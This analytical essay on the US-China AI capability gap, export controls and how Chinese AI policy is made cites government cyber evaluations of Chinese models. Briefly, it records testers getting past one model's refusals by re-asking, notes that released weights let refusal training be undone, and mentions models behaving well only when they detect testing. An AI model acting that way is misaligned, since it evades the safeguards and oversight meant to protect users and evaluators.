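Hsu's account isn't conclusive either. He withheld much of what he heard as confidential, so nobody can check it, and Chinese investors have reasons to sound confident in front of an American visitor. But his account doesn't support the claim that China isn't trying.

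The fast-follower argument could still be partly right, because even a determined competitor learns from the leader. Suppose that Chinese laboratories trail by six months and that American laboratories stop for a year. For the first six months, the Chinese laboratories can still copy American work, so they continue at full speed and draw level. If they then work at half speed without a leader to follow, they end the year three months ahead. The American pause slows them down, since they make nine months of progress instead of twelve, but only after they have caught up.

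These numbers are invented. The most important is the half speed at which Chinese laboratories are assumed to progress alone, which nobody has tested. If they could make no progress alone, they would stop where the Americans stopped, and a pause would work without Beijing's cooperation. If they could continue at nearly full speed, an American pause would do little except change who leads.

### How far behind Chinese models are

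The most careful estimates measure the capability gap in months. An evaluator tests a new Chinese model, finds an older American model that does about as well, and counts the time between the two releases.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). In May, CAISI (2026) used this method to test DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. The model did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher, which on CAISI's scale gives it about 12 times the odds of solving a given task. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller lag for a model from another Chinese company.

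Epoch AI, a research group, compares open-weight models with closed ones regardless of country. Its figure is therefore only a proxy for the gap between China and the United States, though strong open models in its data, such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, are Chinese. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Epoch used a lenient test that counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of comparisons, each based on a random resampling of the test results. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

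AISI tested only hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, the hardest of which would normally require someone with ten years' experience, and then had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attack, finishing below an American model that was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking.

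More recently, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* added an estimate for cyber skills in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

| Evaluator | Date | Models tested | Abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
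| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap in cyber skills had narrowed by July. It may have widened again since. AISI warned in July that its result did not show whether open models would make the same jumps as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Epoch's longer lag in October would be consistent with their not having done so yet. But the two organisations use different tests, which could also explain the longer lag.

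The newest Chinese model that the two governments have tested together is Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. When it came out in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the same 32-step attack, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in about half. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth in a widely used ranking of general ability, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

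Percentage scores can make the gap look tiny when a test becomes easy for all the models, because models of very different strength then score close together. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, against 83.4 for the leader. That gap of 3% was down from 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). In CAISI's May results, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 90% on a well-known set of science questions and GPT-5.5 got 96%, but on hard hacking challenges they got 32% and 71%.

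The estimates in months are also uncertain, with errors in both directions. Developers tune their models to public tests, and according to *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, these tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about two months behind, not eight. In the other direction, Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, objects that CAISI and Epoch run coding tests with very simple tools instead of the software that models learn to use in training, and that a few private tests weigh heavily in CAISI's result.

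A more serious problem is that all these figures describe released models. Epoch AI points out that leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the true American lead may be longer than it looks. If an American company tests a model for three months before release and a Chinese company releases its model immediately, the measured gap is three months too short. In principle, a Chinese company or a military laboratory could also be hiding a strong model that public tests couldn't detect. Which gap matters depends on the danger, because a loss of control can begin with an unreleased model inside a laboratory, whereas criminals usually have to use released models.

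### What a lead of four to eight months means

Suppose the length of the tasks models can do doubles every four months. A model that trails by *m* months can then handle tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(m/4), which is 2 for a 4-month gap, about 3.4 for a 7-month gap and 4 for an 8-month gap. If the best American model could finish a job that takes a skilled person 40 hours, a Chinese model 7 months behind could finish one that takes that person about 12 hours.

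That is a big difference at any given time. But the Chinese model still reaches 40 hours seven months later, even if the American one has reached 135 hours by then. If a 40-hour job is enough to shut down a hospital network, the American lead delays that danger by seven months but doesn't prevent it.

This has already happened on a small scale. No model could complete the 32-step attack until closed American ones did. In July, Kimi K3 also completed it, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real company would be harder to attack. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet shipped to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Such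 attacks endanger Firefox users even if an American model could have produced them better.

The delay is still useful. AISI calls it preparation time, because companies with access to the strongest closed models can find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities spread. But when those abilities spread depends partly on Chinese companies. Moonshot had announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July. In their assessment, published on 23 July, the two governments reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

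After such a release, nobody can withdraw the model. The developer can no longer monitor or ban users, and anyone with the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times. The British and American governments could measure the risk from Kimi K3 but had no obvious way to delay its release, whereas Chinese regulators could presumably have asked for more testing first. For this route to harm, dependence on Chinese policymakers is well above zero. The American lead matters little to the risk of one government misreading an incident, since either country's AI agents could stray into the other's hospital systems.

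### What keeps the lead and what erodes it

America stays ahead mainly because of its advantage in chips. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials under President Biden came to fear that whoever built AGI first would dominate permanently, and they restricted China's access to chips to slow it down. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that America had ten times as much compute as China. He drew on projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, about 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of the chips Nvidia wanted to export.

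Alexander estimated that a tenfold advantage in compute was worth a lead of one to two years, but the measured gap in 2026 has been four to eight months. The gap may be smaller because compute takes time to show up in models, because public tests miss part of the lead, or because Chinese laboratories make up for missing chips by other means.

Renting is one of these. American rules already restricted direct sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could try to use the same chips in a data centre abroad. The Straits Times reports that the restrictions announced on 16 November 2026 are meant to close this loophole. Eleven days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If so, the new rule and related measures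 might extend the American lead by a few months. It is too early to tell whether they will work.

Controls also give China a reason to build its own chips. Hsu's contacts told him that the restrictions had pushed Chinese chip firms to coordinate and had helped them. Bloomberg Intelligence attributes China's recent gains partly to researchers who tune their models for domestic hardware. But Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said that access to chips is his biggest obstacle. The controls may slow Chinese laboratories now and still make them less dependent on American chips in the 2030s.

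Distillation, or training on a better model's answers, lets a laboratory benefit from research it didn't do. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of advanced American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other things. A plausible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so there are fewer answers to copy.

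If that is right, American safeguards stop some criminals directly and also keep some dangerous skills out of Chinese models for a while. This is the best evidence for the fast-follower argument, because an American decision would have changed a Chinese model without anyone talking to Beijing. But the evidence covers only skills that Chinese laboratories can't easily develop for themselves, and Kimi K3 was already better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which was released a month earlier.

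Theft could erase the lead much faster. A spy who copied a model's weights would close the gap for that model overnight and would get whatever the company had not yet released. A lead that took years of research and hundreds of billions of dollars to build could therefore depend on the security of one company's servers. Publishing the weights of a leading American model would have the same effect as theft. There is little public sign that stolen weights explain China's progress so far.

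### Spending the lead on caution

American laboratories could use their lead to go more slowly, with more testing and better security, and still stay ahead. They would not need a channel to Beijing to do this. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a critical essay by Qian, a researcher who studies Chinese AI policy, opens by quoting this warning.

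By that rule, a lead of four to eight months allows at most four to eight months of delay in total. A company that used half of a six-month lead for extra tests of one model would have three months left for the next, though it could regain some time if chip controls widened the gap. Three months of work might be enough to solve some safety problems, but probably not to learn how to control systems that are much more capable than people.

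Alexander argues that ordinary safety rules cost far less than this. The bills he discusses, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He guesses that this testing would cost a company about $25 million, or about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train GPT-6. People at the laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the cost to about 1% of the cost of training. He allows another 1% for stricter rules later, such as outside audits. Together, these costs would reduce America's tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8 times.

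If a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years, and the lead grows with the logarithm of compute, a 2% rise in costs shortens the lead by about three to six days. Alexander contrasts this with chip exports, which could cut the American compute advantage from about thirtyfold to less than twofold. He also thinks safety rules might lengthen the lead, because SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased weights, and the same protection keeps out Chinese spies.

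In his reply on Strange Loop Canon, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of these points but not with the conclusion. His main objection is that the burden of rules goes beyond the salaries of the people who carry them out. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thinks it slows the business by much more than that because everyone else has to wait for it. New rules also tend to grow, as financial regulation did after 2008. He also doubts that Alexander can count on China to stay relaxed about AGI, because Liang already believes in superintelligence and the Chinese government has moved huge sums quickly when it saw a strategic opening.

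Krishnan is right that delay matters more than expense. If a $25 million test held up a release by a month, it would cost a thousandth of the training budget but use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. But his evidence for large delays is an analogy, not a measurement of how much the American bills would slow a laboratory. A company can also run many tests while training continues. For rules that require tests and reports, Alexander's conclusion seems more likely to be right, though the estimate of a few days is probably too low.

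Neither of them defends a long halt by one country. Alexander says most people who want a pause want a mutual one. So the lead gives American laboratories time for routine precautions, and perhaps for a few months of extra care with one frightening model, whether or not anyone is talking to Beijing. It is too short for a halt of several years.

American laboratories may not slow down even for those few months, because nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. Qian spoke to people in Washington who wanted stricter export controls so that America would have room to slow down. When she asked how large the lead had to be, none of them had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological, because each new Chinese success revives the fear of losing, even though tests have shown China behind for the past year. If she's right, export controls could lengthen the lead year after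 year without anyone ever using it to slow down.

Gwern's *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* considers what the winner would do. A country that reached AGI a year before China could sabotage Chinese projects, try to have the UN ban them, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of fast growth before China caught up. Gwern doubts that those who favour racing have chosen any of these. He draws a comparison with the American atomic bomb, which gave other countries, above all the Soviet Union, a reason to build their own. Unless the leader is willing to stop China by force, China will sooner or later have a system of similar power.

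### How the lead affects talks

Some people who believe American laboratories lead see that as a reason to talk to China. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says Trump's confidence that the US is ahead gives him more leeway to approve discussions on AI. A president who thought the US was behind would be easier to accuse of negotiating from weakness. Chan also thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

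Trump's belief about who leads matters more here than measurements of the lead. Kimi K3 shook confidence in the American lead in July, but two months later Trump agreed to a dialogue while insisting that the United States was far ahead. This fits Chan's account, though Trump also wanted progress on trade and might have agreed for that reason.

Beijing has less incentive to agree to a freeze. If both countries stopped developing AI today, the United States would keep the better models and most of the compute, and China would be agreeing to stay behind. Chinese officials who expect domestic chips to improve have another reason to wait. They might accept a warning line or shared testing methods much more readily than a freeze, because these leave China free to catch up. A smaller gap would make a freeze seem fairer to them, but it would also make many Americans afraid to slow down at all.

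The measures that protect the lead can also hinder talks, although the rule on overseas data centres did not stop Trump and Xi from meeting in Shenzhen three days later. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that he wasn't surprised the leaders had avoided discussing chips in detail, since Beijing was more concerned with the general direction of relations.

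## The argument that Chinese decisions are made at the top

Xi Jinping himself decided to cancel the stock-market launch of Ant Group, a finance company linked to Alibaba. He also gave ministries feedback on their plan to crack down on private tutoring, and he associated himself with the long lockdowns of the zero-COVID policy. Sceptics of channels expect him to be just as involved in the big decisions about AI. If they are right, a foreign scientist who spends two days with professors in Beijing has met nobody with influence over those decisions, and ten more such meetings would not help much.

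The examples come from *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), in which Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, used them to make nearly the opposite point. Xi can dictate policy when he takes a strong interest, but he did not seem to have done so with AI rules. State media often describe him as directing policy in other fields, but they had not done so for AI rules, and the rules lacked the uncompromising style of the policies he has taken over. Sheehan thinks Xi sets the direction and can block anything he dislikes, while other people work out the content of the rules.

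### Reading the rules backwards

Sheehan calls his method reverse engineering. He takes a finished regulation, splits it into its terms, concepts and requirements, and looks for where each first appeared, whether in newspapers, academic papers, company reports or earlier official documents. He also interviewed some of the people who advised the drafters.

The phrase "algorithmic recommendation" is unusual enough that Sheehan could date its arrival in state media. Before late 2016 it appeared there only once every couple of months. Then official outlets began to attack Toutiao, a popular news app whose software chose stories to suit each reader. In September 2017 the website of the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, criticised such software three days in a row. Sheehan concludes that China's first binding rules on algorithms grew out of the party's wish to decide what people read,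 rather than worry about AI as such.

He sorts the influences on a rule into four layers:

- Real-world events create a problem and limit the possible answers. The release of ChatGPT did this for the rules on generative AI.
- Xi's views and party ideology determine what officials count as a problem and which answers they can consider.
- In what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", scholars, journalists, scientists and company lobbyists argue about solutions.
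- The party and state bureaucracies turn some of those ideas into binding text.

A proposal can move back and forth between the layers several times. For the AI rules he studied, most of the work happened in the last two layers, which are also the easiest for foreigners to reach.

The method starts from provisions that survived, so it misses proposals that officials rejected, and nobody can use these papers to work out how often scholars get their way. Even when a provision matches a professor's article, officials may have included it because they already wanted it. Sheehan's interviews help with the second problem but not the first.

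### Delivery workers and deepfakes

In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published a long investigation into food-delivery workers. China had about 6 million of them, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98% of the market. Their algorithms set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic, and some died. The reporter drew heavily on Chinese sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who had spent years surveying the riders.

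The article spread quickly and state media joined in the criticism. In July 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, told delivery platforms to improve their algorithms, and seven agencies followed with guidelines against using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times. In August the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules on recommendation algorithms. The draft included protection for workers whose schedules and pay are set by software, even though the CAC's usual concern was online content. According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), advisers who worked on the draft said this protection was included because of the Renwu article.

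So an idea went from academic fieldwork to a draft national rule within a year of reaching the public, with no sign that Xi had asked for it. But the sociologists succeeded because millions of people were angry, and the CAC, which monitors online discussion, is unusually sensitive to public anger. The state was much less open to the workers. Police often detained the leaders of delivery strikes, and the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser in early 2021. A foreign scientist worried about runaway AI has the same kind of evidence as the sociologists, but without the public outcry that helped them.

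Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, had more influence over wording. In 2019 an internet user put one actress's face on another's in a clip from an old television series, and Chinese officials began to worry about deepfakes. Tencent hoped to make money from AI-generated media and did not want strict rules to stifle the business. In a May 2020 report, its research institute argued that the word "deepfake" was unscientific when applied to all such media, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead.

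State media had never used the term "deep synthesis", and in December 2020 the party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" when it ordered regulation of the subject. The draft that the CAC published in January 2022 used "deep synthesis" in its title and text, and "deepfake" appeared only in an accompanying article. The officials carrying out the Central Committee's order had therefore changed its central term, though Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent lobbied for the change or the drafters simply picked up a useful term.

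An outsider who supplies a concept can't control what officials do with it, and here they also changed its reach, perhaps to Tencent's disadvantage. The company had listed many harmless uses of deep synthesis, from writing text to sharpening images, to show how valuable it was. The CAC adopted a similarly broad definition and regulated everything it covered.

These cases fit the way the CAC works. It knows a great deal about censorship but less about the technology, so it may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation and ask some of them to write parts of it. The draft then circulates among the regulator's other bureaus and the relevant ministries, goes out for public comment, and returns to the ministries. Each bureau has its own advisers, so a foreigner who wants to influence a draft would need to know which bureau is writing it and whom its head trusts, and a famous professor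 may be the wrong person to approach.

### Where this evidence runs out

Sheehan chose to study rules that the CAC drafted on online content and the rights of users and workers. Those rules, such as protections for delivery riders, didn't require Beijing to accept a military disadvantage. A pause in training frontier models might mean losing a chance to catch up with the United States, and a warning of an AI incident might concern an attack already under way. Xi and the security bodies would have far more reason to keep such decisions for themselves. The incident channel came out of Xi's meeting with Trump.

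But ordinary regulation and security overlap. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in large models, agents and computing clusters. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*, the commerce ministry warned that attackers could use the technologies against critical infrastructure, defence systems or government networks. This was a security measure, but two ministries drafted it and invited public comments until 15 November. Exporters had to start registering the technologies at once, so the consultation did not delay the government much, and a published draft does not show that comments changed anything. Still, experts whom those ministries trust had a chance to comment on a list of dangerous technologies.

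The same experts may also move from content regulation to AI safety. In 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Shi Lin of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, led the committee that did the work. In September 2023 the alliance founded a committee on AI safety and security and put Shi in charge of that too. If Chinese regulators start requiring dangerous-capability tests before a model's release, people like Shi may well write the first version of the tests.

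Decisions on military AI are much harder to trace. The Politburo, the party's inner leadership, holds study sessions where an expert usually lectures, and People's Daily Online publishes a list of the sessions and their lecturers. University scientists spoke about basic research and energy. But a lecturer from the Academy of Military Sciences spoke about military governance in July 2023, and an officer of the Joint Staff Department spoke about border, coastal and air defence in July 2024. Leaders do not make decisions at study sessions, so this only hints that Xi hears from the military on military matters. Few foreign AI scientists ever meet members of the Chinese military.

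### What leaders say about AI risk

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first since 2018. In the official summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi emphasized better domestic chips and software and the use of AI in science most. But he also said AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for new laws and a system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

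China specialists disagreed about how much this meant. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, noted that the leadership had never before called the risks "unprecedented". The summary also had a whole paragraph on safety, where such documents usually have a sentence or two. But it didn't name a particular technology or describe how a disaster might happen, and Chinese ethics guidelines from 2021 had already described similar warning systems. Wagner and Zhou concluded that Xi had put more emphasis on an existing policy.

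Helen Toner was struck by how little had changed. The summary did not mention large language models, agents or superintelligence. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* says he founded a well-known contest for driverless vehicles and, in 1986, co-founded an AI institute. Toner saw the choice of a computer vision expert as a sign that the newest systems were not the Politburo's main interest. If she is right, the scientists most worried about catastrophe were not at the session.

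Xi said that AI could be a "global public good", a phrase that Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment traces to international statements such as one that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Venice in 2024. Xue Lan of Tsinghua had also led the drafting of a 2024 paper that called AI safety a global public good. But Xi seems to have changed the meaning. If AI safety is a public good, countries should be careful for everyone's sake. Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, in a passage about helping developing countries, which implies that countries should share the technology widely. Even if Xi got the phrase from the scientists, he may not have adopted their argument for caution.

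By July 2026, the Politburo had still held only those two sessions devoted to AI, by UDN's count. The closest since then was a session on "future industries" on 30 January 2026, which covered fields such as nuclear fusion and quantum computing. About a quarter of the current Politburo's sessions have dealt with technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023, according to Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang led a separate State Council session on AI on 11 February, where he called for faster innovation and wider use.

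Xi went further on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that he spoke of a "loss of control" over AI. He had applied the idea to future technologies in general at the January session, but this was his first known mention of it for AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed out that leaders usually leave safety to the end of a speech, but Xi gave it a prominent place. She thinks Chinese leaders saw the danger as distant while Chinese models were far behind, and take it more seriously now that the models are close to the frontier.

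Arcesati is not sure that Xi means the same thing by "controllable" as a safety researcher in California would. Chinese officials have used the word to describe technology that the party can control politically, that hackers can't break into, or that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech used "human control" to mean preserving people's judgement and power as well. Xi seemed in November 2025 to see AI more as a way to help the party control the internet than as a threat to that control, according to the summary in CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025).

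The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has a different list of worries. In September 2026 he described six risks, which etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026) sets out:

- enemies could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours;
- American models such as Mythos make cyberattacks cheaper and easier;
- Chinese users leak secrets to foreign AI products;
- the United States keeps advanced technology from its rivals;
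- biased or opaque algorithms disturb social order;
- AI is changing how wars are fought.

The list does not include an AI system escaping its developers' control. In five of its six items, the danger comes mainly from people, above all foreigners, who misuse AI or gain from it. One article can't show everything the ministry thinks, and Chen did ask for a platform to monitor AI risks. But if he is typical of security officials, scientists' years of warnings have influenced Xi's speeches more than they have influenced the people who would help Xi judge a foreign incident. A message about loss of control would be new to those people, and it would come from a country they already distrust.

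### The advisers in between

A few scholars have both foreign colleagues and access to Chinese leaders. One is Andrew Yao, who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and received a public letter of praise from Xi. He is also among the bluntest of the scientists worried about AI, and told the 2024 World AI Conference that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

Xue Lan advises the State Council. A committee he chaired for the science ministry published ethical norms in 2021 that called for AI to always remain under human control. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that Xue has lectured at three study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. It interpreted Xi's 2025 call for risk warning and emergency response as a sign that Xue's and Yao's ideas had reached the top leadership. This is plausible, but the government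 had revised its general emergency plan two months earlier, so Xi's officials could have drawn on that instead.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, heads the security studies centre at Tsinghua and has held talks with American think tanks for years. She too warns about future AI systems, but she isn't a neutral messenger. In February 2025 she publicly challenged Yoshua Bengio's warnings about open models, arguing that people find problems more easily when a model is open. China, whose companies publish their models, takes the same position. Advisers keep their access partly by staying within government policy, so a foreigner who needs them to argue against it is asking them to risk that access.

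Fu, Yao, Xue, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are the best-known figures behind the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Fu described it as China's version of the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs the association's history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and party documents.

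Their account begins with a small group of Chinese scientists who were worried about advanced AI by the late 2010s. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Chinese experts watched Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes and began to want one of their own. When the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed it. The following month the party leadership endorsed a system for supervising AI safety but did not specify which risks it should cover. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. A coalition won the role and first appeared in public at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

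Singer and colleagues think the government supported CnAISDA mainly to have a seat in international discussions. Because it was a coalition, officials didn't have to choose between the rivals, and it committed them to very little. It had no power to test Chinese models and seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. It was unclear which government department was behind it, though Fu said it had official support.

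By June 2025, CnAISDA's main achievement was giving foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to contact. At its Paris launch, it had also circulated a proposal for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic risks. Some of its members tested models, but under their own names, as they had before CnAISDA was founded. Its standing abroad had not led to safety rules in China. Public accounts of anything it has done since are hard to find. Beijing has meanwhile put its effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai body aimed largely at developing countries, which may leave CnAISDA with less to do.

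Singer and colleagues expected the association to matter mostly by strengthening the people in it, and that seems right. The association is weak evidence that safety-minded scholars can change what Chinese companies do, but much better evidence that they can get a government to back an institution it hadn't planned, as long as the institution also serves the government's interests.

### What centralisation does to influence

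A channel's influence is the chance that its message reaches a decision-maker, multiplied by the chance that the message then changes the decision. If the sceptics are right that Chinese decisions are made at the top, this centralisation lowers the first chance but raises the second, because nobody else can overrule the person who hears the message.

Suppose that power over a decision is spread among many agencies (all the numbers here are invented). A channel might have a 50% chance of reaching someone with a say and a 4% chance that this person then changes the outcome, which gives it a 2% chance of changing the decision. If one leader decides, the channel might have only a 5% chance of reaching him, but if a message that reaches him has a 40% chance of changing his decision, the overall chance is still 2%. The sceptics' argument therefore holds only if the leader is hard to persuade as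 well as hard to reach.

Xi may well be both. He hears about AI from people who want growth, chips and military strength as well as from people who fear a catastrophe, so 40% is probably too high. At 10%, influence falls to 0.5%, and in the earlier invented example even 1% was too little to make a channel worth having. The message also has to pass through an adviser, an official who summarises it and perhaps an aide who decides what Xi reads. If all three handle it and each has a 40% chance of passing it on intact, about 6% of messages reach Xi intact, and some of the rest arrive distorted.

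When Xi does change his mind, officials throughout the country respond. After the April 2025 session, provincial leaders hurried to show they agreed with him, according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*. But they were taking up its headline priority, homegrown technology. A sentence about risk in the middle of a speech about self-reliance won't automatically get the same response. Centralisation also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a leader who has adopted bad advice in public is slow to drop it.

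Foreigners have some access to the top. On 13 October 2026 Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, discussed the development and governance of AI with the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school, which is chaired by Tim Cook of Apple and made up of foreign executives and scholars. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that Ding asked the members to support the Shanghai organisation and that they promised to stay in the Chinese market. Nothing in the account suggests a serious conversation about catastrophe, and courtesy meetings rarely allow one. But the board has had 26 years to build this access, so someone with one urgent point to make might do better to brief a board member than to start a new dialogue.

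Another dialogue adds little if it relies on Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng to pass its message to top leaders, as other dialogues already do. A channel to people who brief the military, or to the officials who would draft a testing rule, would be harder to build but would add much more.

### Persuading, informing and learning

So far "influence" has meant persuasion, which is the hardest kind of influence to have from outside. Xi would have to accept an argument for China giving something up, and hear it from people he trusts more than foreigners. The delivery-worker rules show that scholars can persuade a regulator when the public is on their side, but there is no comparable example involving a pause or military AI.

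Informing officials is easier than persuading them. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly understood so little of the technology that the companies had to explain it with metaphors. Such officials want facts, and they can use them without agreeing with whoever supplied them. If a foreign laboratory has found that models behave well in tests because they can tell they are being tested, a Chinese engineer can check the result on a Chinese model. The finding can then go into a testing standard without Xi hearing of it. If Xi asks about the problem later, during a crisis, an adviser who already understands it can answer in minutes.

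People can learn what Beijing thinks without reaching the top. In 2020 the industry alliance that worked for the CAC posted a slide deck online about its first year of work on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The deck roughly outlined the rules that followed over the next two years. Some of this information requires only a good translator. But specialists who have read all of Xi's Shanghai speech still can't tell what he meant by loss of control, and a foreigner who knows the people who advise on such speeches could at least ask them.

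Understanding Beijing better mainly improves decisions made elsewhere. If American officials assume Chinese talk of AI risk is propaganda, they may never propose a joint safety test that Beijing would have accepted. If they assume it is sincere, they may offer concessions and get nothing in return. Either mistake could do serious harm, and a few conversations with the right people could make it less likely.

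Foreigners may learn from an unrepresentative sample. The Chinese scholars who come to safety dialogues are the ones who care about safety, and even Singer, who thinks they are gaining influence, calls them a minority in Chinese technology policy. After a week with them, a visitor could come home believing that Beijing is ready for a pause, even though the state security ministry is worried about American models and the premier is asking for faster adoption. Chinese hosts may also say what they think visitors want to hear, or what their government wants foreigners to believe. A channel meant for learning would need to include officials from the industry ministry, company engineers and, if possible, retired officers, many of whom would think catastrophic risk is exaggerated.

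## The argument that China follows Western rules

80,000 Hours notes that laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing publish AI safety research whose ideas often match those of Western organisations. Chinese companies have made promises much like those of American companies, and Chinese officials now warn that AI could escape human control, as researchers in California and London did years earlier. Sceptics infer that a good rule made in Washington, Brussels or London will reach China by itself, so the irreplaceability of channels is close to zero.

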